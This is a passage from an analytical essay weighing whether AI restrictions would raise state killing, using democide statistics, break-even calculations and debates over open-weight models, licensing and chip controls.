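American and European governments, or companies under their laws, might control much of the most powerful AI. One could therefore argue that the right reference class for how they would use it is established democracies, not the regimes of Stalin and Mao. Established democracies account for only about 1% of the killing in Rummel's original table, and almost none of the killing by states of their own citizens. The later tests support this argument. Harff found that full democracies rarely collapse into the kind of crisis that leads to mass killing, and Butcher and colleagues seem to have found no liberal democracy that began a campaign of targeted killing after 1945.

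The objection is strong for killings of citizens but much weaker for killings of foreigners. Rummel found no significant link between totalitarian power and the number of foreigners a regime kills. His explanation was that "islands" of near-absolute power appear inside democracies at war, when the armed forces work in secret. The statistics also leave out help given to other killers, because they count deaths by perpetrator. In 1965 and 1966, Indonesia's army and its allies murdered between 500,000 and a million people, mostly suspected communists, with American encouragement and intelligence, but all those deaths are assigned to Indonesia.

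A government can also move from one class to another. Germany was a democracy in 1932, and a forecast of its next fifteen years based on the record of democracies would have been badly wrong. The German constitution let the president rule by decree in an emergency. Friedrich Ebert, a Social Democrat, used this power more than a hundred times, often to defend the republic. In February 1933, Hitler's government used the same power to suspend civil liberties.

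Germany in 1932 was hardly an established democracy, however. It had been democratic for only 14 years, and had been through a lost war, hyperinflation and a depression. In the 1990s, the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that no democracy had ever collapsed at an income per person above Argentina's in 1975. That finding is weaker now, because V-Dem judged that Hungary, an EU member much richer than Argentina was in 1975, had stopped being a democracy by 2018. But Hungary's government carried out no mass killing, so a rich democracy can fail without killing like Germany's after 1933.

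A regime that replaces a democracy can use the tools the democracy built. Before the Second World War, the Netherlands kept an unusually complete population register, which recorded people's religion. The German occupiers used it to find Jews. About three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with about a quarter in France, although the register was only one reason for the difference.

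Surveillance tools can also be put to new uses without a change of regime. According to Bondank (2026), in *The Law Can't Keep Up with Flock's AI Surveillance*, the American company Flock promised a system to read number plates and built one that can track dissenters. Ozturk (2026), in *How the AI Surveillance Dragnet Is Powering Mass Deportation*, reports that the American government increasingly relies on surveillance tools to deport people. Privacy International's *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026) lists facial recognition at protests as an example of authoritarian use. India holds competitive elections, but V-Dem has classed it as an electoral autocracy in recent years, so which class applies to the Delhi police is itself open to dispute.

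A better estimate would start from the record of democracies and account for the chance that democracy ends. Suppose, as in the invented rates used earlier, that there is one mass killing per 5,000 years of democratic rule and one per 500 years for governments in general. Suppose also that a democracy has a 0.5% chance of ending each year, that it then becomes as dangerous as an average government, and that it never recovers.

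| Class used | Chance of a mass killing within 50 years | Within 200 years |
|---|---|---|
| Always a democracy | 1% | 4% |
| A democracy that may end | 2% | 15% |
| Governments in general | 10% | 33% |

Over 50 years, the estimate is much closer to the figure for democracies than to the figure for all governments. Over 200 years, it is nearly four times the figure for democracies, and most of the risk comes from the years after democracy ends. The result depends heavily on the assumption that democracy never returns. That assumption would have been too pessimistic for most of the twentieth century, when Germany, Spain and Argentina all became democracies again. But AI could make it more realistic by removing the ruler's need for people who might refuse orders.

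## From past deaths to a choice of policy

The argument from past killing depends on its fourth premise, that a rule about AI would make governments kill more. If the rule wouldn't do that, the historical totals don't count against it. Road accidents kill far more people than house fires, but that isn't a reason to oppose smoke alarms, because smoke alarms don't cause road accidents. Even if the rule would make governments kill more, nobody can work out how much more from the totals alone.

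### A break-even calculation

Suppose that non-state groups kill M people a year and governments kill D. A rule cuts non-state deaths by a fraction r but raises state killing by a fraction s. It saves rM lives and costs sD, and the two are equal when:

s = rM/D

The table shows the break-even increase in state killing for a rule that halves non-state deaths (r = 0.5). If state killing rises by more than this, the rule causes more deaths than it prevents.

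| Figures used | Non-state deaths a year (M) | State killings a year (D) | Break-even rise in state killing (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism in 2025, and Rummel's average for the century | 5,582 | 2.62 million | 0.1% |
| The same, plus a 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 20 million | 205,582 | 2.62 million | 4% |
| Uppsala, average for 1989–2025 | 17,000 | 27,000 | 31% |
| Uppsala, 2025 only | 70,600 | 5,900 | 600% |

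With Rummel's average, a rule that halved terrorism would do net harm if it raised state killing by much more than a thousandth. The same rule would break even with Uppsala's figures for 2025 if governments killed about seven times as many people as before.

The 0.1% result compares a whole century of state killing with a single, unusually quiet year for terrorism. Using one year for terrorism hardly matters, because Rummel's average for non-state killing is about 5,900 deaths a year. The choice of D matters more, because 2.62 million assumes that governments will keep killing at the century's average rate, although by Rummel's count they had slowed to about 400,000 deaths a year by the 1990s. Using that lower figure raises the break-even point to 0.7%.

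Both numbers behind the 600% result come from the same source and year. But the result leaves out killings in government custody, and it drops to about 6% if the El Fasher massacre counts as killing by a de facto government.

The 1% chance of an attack that kills 20 million people is invented. It adds 200,000 expected deaths a year, about 36 times the actual toll of terrorism in 2025, so nearly all of the 4% comes from an event that has never happened. The calculation also includes a rare catastrophe on only one side of the comparison. Adding the same chance of a 20-million-death catastrophe to both columns of Uppsala's 2025 figures gives a break-even point of about 66%.

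In all four calculations, r = 0.5 is much too high for ordinary attacks. Most terrorists use guns and bombs, and a rule about AI would have saved nobody in El Fasher. If AI contributes to one death in a hundred and the rule prevents half of those, the 600% becomes 6% and the 0.1% becomes 0.001%. A rule might halve the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic, though. Dropping ordinary terrorism from the calculation with the 20-million-death attack lowers the result only from 3.9% to 3.8%, so the case for restriction depends almost entirely on rare catastrophes.

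Expressing the harm as a percentage also makes D look more important than it is. A rule that halves a 1% yearly chance of 20 million deaths saves an expected 100,000 lives a year. To cancel that benefit, the rule would have to add a 0.5% yearly chance that a regime kills 20 million people. This calculation doesn't use Rummel's total, so halving all his figures wouldn't change the break-even point.

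### How much misuse would a rule prevent?

The value of r depends on what attackers could use instead. For open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a test of "marginal risk", meaning how much a release adds to the danger that existing models and other technologies already pose. Blocking a model achieves little if attackers can download a similar one. The report also warns that small increases in risk can add up, so a regulator who allows each of them may end up permitting a large total increase.

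*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that any one country is unlikely to be able to contain open-weight models, because people can copy them across borders. It also argues that policies that only restrict access may make use harder to monitor without reducing risk proportionately. For example, someone who can't use a monitored American service might run a foreign model on a private computer, where no company would see what they were doing.

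According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), misuse of the largest open-weight models is mainly a risk from well-resourced actors, since others lack the means to run and adapt them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also names well-resourced actors as the ones for whom open release lowers the barrier. If so, the risk comes mainly from governments, which have the most resources, and from other well-resourced actors. A restriction would then prevent fewer attacks by lone individuals than the usual scenarios suggest, at least until the hardware gets cheaper.

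### The case that restriction need not concentrate power

Safety advocates have worried about state power for years. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) warn that governments afraid of terrorism might turn to intense surveillance and keep AI for a trusted minority, which could lead to a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. They still want companies to offer dangerous capabilities only through cloud services, after checking who their customers are, and developers to show that a model poses minimal risk of catastrophe before letting people download it. Under their proposals, extremely dangerous systems would either not exist or belong to a "democratically accountable body", and monitoring would stay at the lowest level that keeps the risk negligible.

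A licence requirement doesn't by itself turn a democracy into a dictatorship. Democracies license pilots and drug companies without coming close to Stalin's Russia, and Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, points out that the United States won the Cold War with fairly strict rules on nuclear material. The comparison has limits, since AI, unlike an aircraft, could be used to read everyone's messages.

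Open Forum goes further and says that nobody wants governments to have limitless access while individuals and companies have none. That is nearly right, but *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* comes close to accepting such an arrangement, though ordinary people would still get AI systems that a central authority had first made safe.

The same post makes a better argument for early limits. Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper as methods improve, so the number of people who could build a dangerous one keeps growing. If a government waits to act, it may have to watch everybody instead of a few large companies. A large attack could also produce the surveillance that critics of restriction fear. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, within seven weeks of September 11. If a rule prevents an attack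 that would have led to emergency powers, s could be negative.

Open release also helps dictators. Any secret police force can download the model, even in a poor country with no AI industry, and monitoring camera footage doesn't require the most advanced model.

Open release may matter less for the most powerful dictatorships. In a statement Anthropic published in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, names authoritarian governments with superior AI as his main concern. Such a government could train a model in secret and give it only to its army and security ministry, so he calls whether other models are open "irrelevant" to this danger. Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models. He wants to keep advanced chips out of China, stop Chinese companies from copying American models by training on their outputs at industrial scale, and test all sufficiently capable models, open or closed,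 before release.

Chip controls restrict access, but they target a state. If they work, they reduce the danger from that government, so the fourth premise can't be true of every restriction. They also favour the United States, which is good only if American institutions restrain their own government.

### The case that it does

Zuckerberg, whose company Meta plans to offer its AI to billions of people, calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" in *The Future is for Everyone*. He finds it strange to treat extreme concentration of power as the only safe path, because trusting an absolute power to be kind has not gone well. Kahn reports that David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, similarly calls frontier AI "too powerful to centralize".

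A commenter on the post about offense-dominant weapons defends private access more bluntly, calling cheap offensive weapons "a good thing". The commenter argues that rulers exploited the masses as long as they safely could, and that ordinary people gained political power once a peasant could learn to shoot a knight. The commenter sees North Korea as the result of a government having a deterrent when its citizens have none.

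The evidence for this history is mixed. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, and found that 53% of the nonviolent ones succeeded, against 26% of the violent ones. People may choose nonviolence where they already have better odds, but unarmed refusal has brought down governments, including Kapp's. The comparison with firearms also fails for disease, because someone who releases a pathogen can't choose who catches it, as a peasant with a gun could choose to aim at a knight.

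Peace Magazine's *Shall We Democratize AI?* (2026) describes an online meeting where the same disagreement came up. Brian von Herzen, a technologist, wanted communities to run their own models so that they could "bring a gun to a gunfight". The moderator, Metta Spencer, asked how a model in the local library would stop a lethal strain of Ebola that somebody had already released. It wouldn't stop the virus, but a model on a private computer could help people in other ways, such as sifting evidence of official abuses or serving a newspaper that the government has cut off from commercial services. Few of these uses require knowledge of how to make a virus, so a narrow rule about biology would take little away from citizens who want to resist a government. Zuckerberg seems to accept this, since Open Forum notes that he exempts biological threats from his balance of power. A narrow rule is harder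 to write for hacking, because the skills that protect a dissident's phone also help someone break into a hospital's computers.

Open models don't make citizens equal to the state either. Amodei told critics that open models only partly solve the concentration of power, because people still need computing power to run them. A government and a village could have the same model, but the government could run a million copies of it.

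The critics have a stronger case when they warn that a restriction gives later rulers a point of control. On 12 June 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the Trump administration directed Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic took both models offline, days after releasing Fable widely, and said the directive did not specify the security concerns. The Commerce Department soon lifted the controls. Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) reports that the department never explained them.

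Each side can cite this episode. It shows how easily officials can cut people off from a model that only one company runs, without giving a reason. But they did this without a licensing law, ten days after the president signed an order under which government vetting of models was voluntary for developers. A statute that made officials publish evidence and answer to a court might reduce their arbitrary power. Anthropic asked for something similar, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

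The directive would have had no effect on an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this irreversibility among the dangers of open release, since nobody can recall a model that turns out to help terrorists. But a future despot couldn't recall it either, so whether irreversibility is good or bad depends on whether terrorists or despots are the greater danger.

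### Comparing rules by the power they hand over

"Restriction" covers measures that give officials very different amounts of power.

| Rule | Power it gives officials |
|---|---|
| Cleaner indoor air, disease monitoring and checks on DNA orders | Hardly any power over AI |
| Liability for developers | Courts can award damages after AI causes harm |
| Mandatory safety tests, without a veto | Officials learn what a model can do before the public does |
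| Customer checks for dangerous capabilities | Officials might demand the companies' records of users |
| Power to block releases | Officials can keep a model from everyone |
| Ban on running open-weight models | Officials need to find out what people run on their own computers |
| Government monopoly | Officials hold the strongest models and decide who else may use any |

Measures against disease itself look best on this scale. They could also prevent deaths from natural epidemics, and measures such as better ventilation would be of little use to a tyrant. Von Herzen similarly proposed safeguards on synthetic biology instead of locking down models. Spencer replied that AI has no equivalent of scarce uranium, because anyone can copy the weights. He is right about the model, but making a virus still takes materials and laboratory work, and a government can control some of those. None of these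 measures would protect against a cyberattack.

A ban on running open-weight models seems to offer the worst trade-off. Reason's *China has become an excuse to crack down on AI freedom* (2026) accuses foreign policy hawks and safety activists of trying to stop companies from running such models on their own computers. Anthropic thinks that banning American businesses from using these models would not reduce misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This puts r close to zero in the break-even formula, so almost any increase in state killing makes the ban harmful.

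The power to block releases is the hardest case. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators want a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws, removing one of the places where people could contest a bad federal decision. A veto over a short list of tested dangers, with published reasons and a right of appeal, gives a would-be despot much less power than a veto over anything an official calls a threat to national security.

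It also matters whether a rule binds the government. Kahn thinks it would probably be a bad idea for the United States to exempt models built for national security. The exemption would leave the most dangerous systems untested in the hands of the only organisation that could use them for mass repression. A halt to development could avoid this problem if it also applied to the state. danielms, who works for a company that serves open-weight models, argues in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (2026) that governments could stop frontier development without banning such models. Whoever enforced the halt would still need the power to inspect data centres.

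Rules can give power to companies too. Sacks accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that it wants rules so burdensome that only Anthropic can easily comply. Amodei answers that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or cover only the most advanced models. These exemptions protect small firms but don't increase the number of companies at the frontier. If only two or three companies have the best AI, plotters who need it for a coup have fewer companies to subvert.

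Kahn replies to Sacks that San Francisco regulates its restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them. But a frontier AI company costs far more to start than a restaurant, and the cost of training would probably keep the number of such companies small even without any rules.

### The deaths that states prevent

Rummel's totals don't account for the people whom governments saved from being killed by others. The United Nations counted about 458,000 homicides worldwide in 2021, about eighty times the number of deaths from terrorism in 2025, and the number might be much higher without police and courts. Thomas Hobbes argued in 1651 that people without a common power over them live in a state of war.

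The psychologist Steven Pinker gave this view its best-known statistical defence in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Across 27 societies without a state, he found an average of 524 deaths in war per 100,000 people per year. If the world had lost people to war at that rate between 1900 and 1987, about 14 million would have died each year, compared with the 1.9 million a year whom Rummel says governments murdered. (Rummel's figure omits soldiers killed in battle, but they would not come close to filling the gap.)

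Many anthropologists reject these comparisons. Brian Ferguson argues that Pinker's archaeological evidence is a selection of unusually violent sites. Douglas Fry objects that outsiders from the surrounding states did much of the killing counted as tribal war in two of the societies on such lists, the Ache of Paraguay and the Hiwi of Venezuela. Fry and Patrik Söderberg examined 148 lethal events in 21 nomadic foraging societies and found that more than half involved one killer and one victim. Nearly half of the events came from one society, the Tiwi of northern Australia.

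Group size also distorts the rates. A raid that kills five people in a band of 100 kills 5% of its population, a share that few countries have ever lost in one year of war. Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt found that the share of people who die in war falls as populations grow, in both states and non-state societies. Larger societies might therefore look more peaceful even if their people were no less violent.

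Written records give firmer evidence from Europe. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimates that homicide rates fell from between 20 and 40 per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages to about 1 in the twentieth century, while states replaced families and lords in punishing violence. Better medicine explains part of the fall, since many medieval victims would survive their wounds today, and changes in manners and wealth probably explain some of the rest. If stronger states account for a drop of only 10 per 100,000, that is still 45,000 lives saved a year in a population of 450 million, roughly that of the European Union.

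These historical totals have the same weakness as Rummel's when used to defend a policy. Police and courts already exist, so the choice today is rarely between a state and no state. Giving officials a veto over AI models would not reduce stabbings. The veto would have a larger benefit if AI let small groups kill millions, because preventing a single attack might then save more lives than decades of ordinary policing.

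States also differ in how they use their power over violence. Several western European democracies have some of the lowest homicide rates on record and have killed hardly any of their own citizens since 1945, so keeping the peace doesn't require the absolute power that Rummel feared. Sudan's government, by contrast, encouraged private violence by arming the militias that grew into the Rapid Support Forces.
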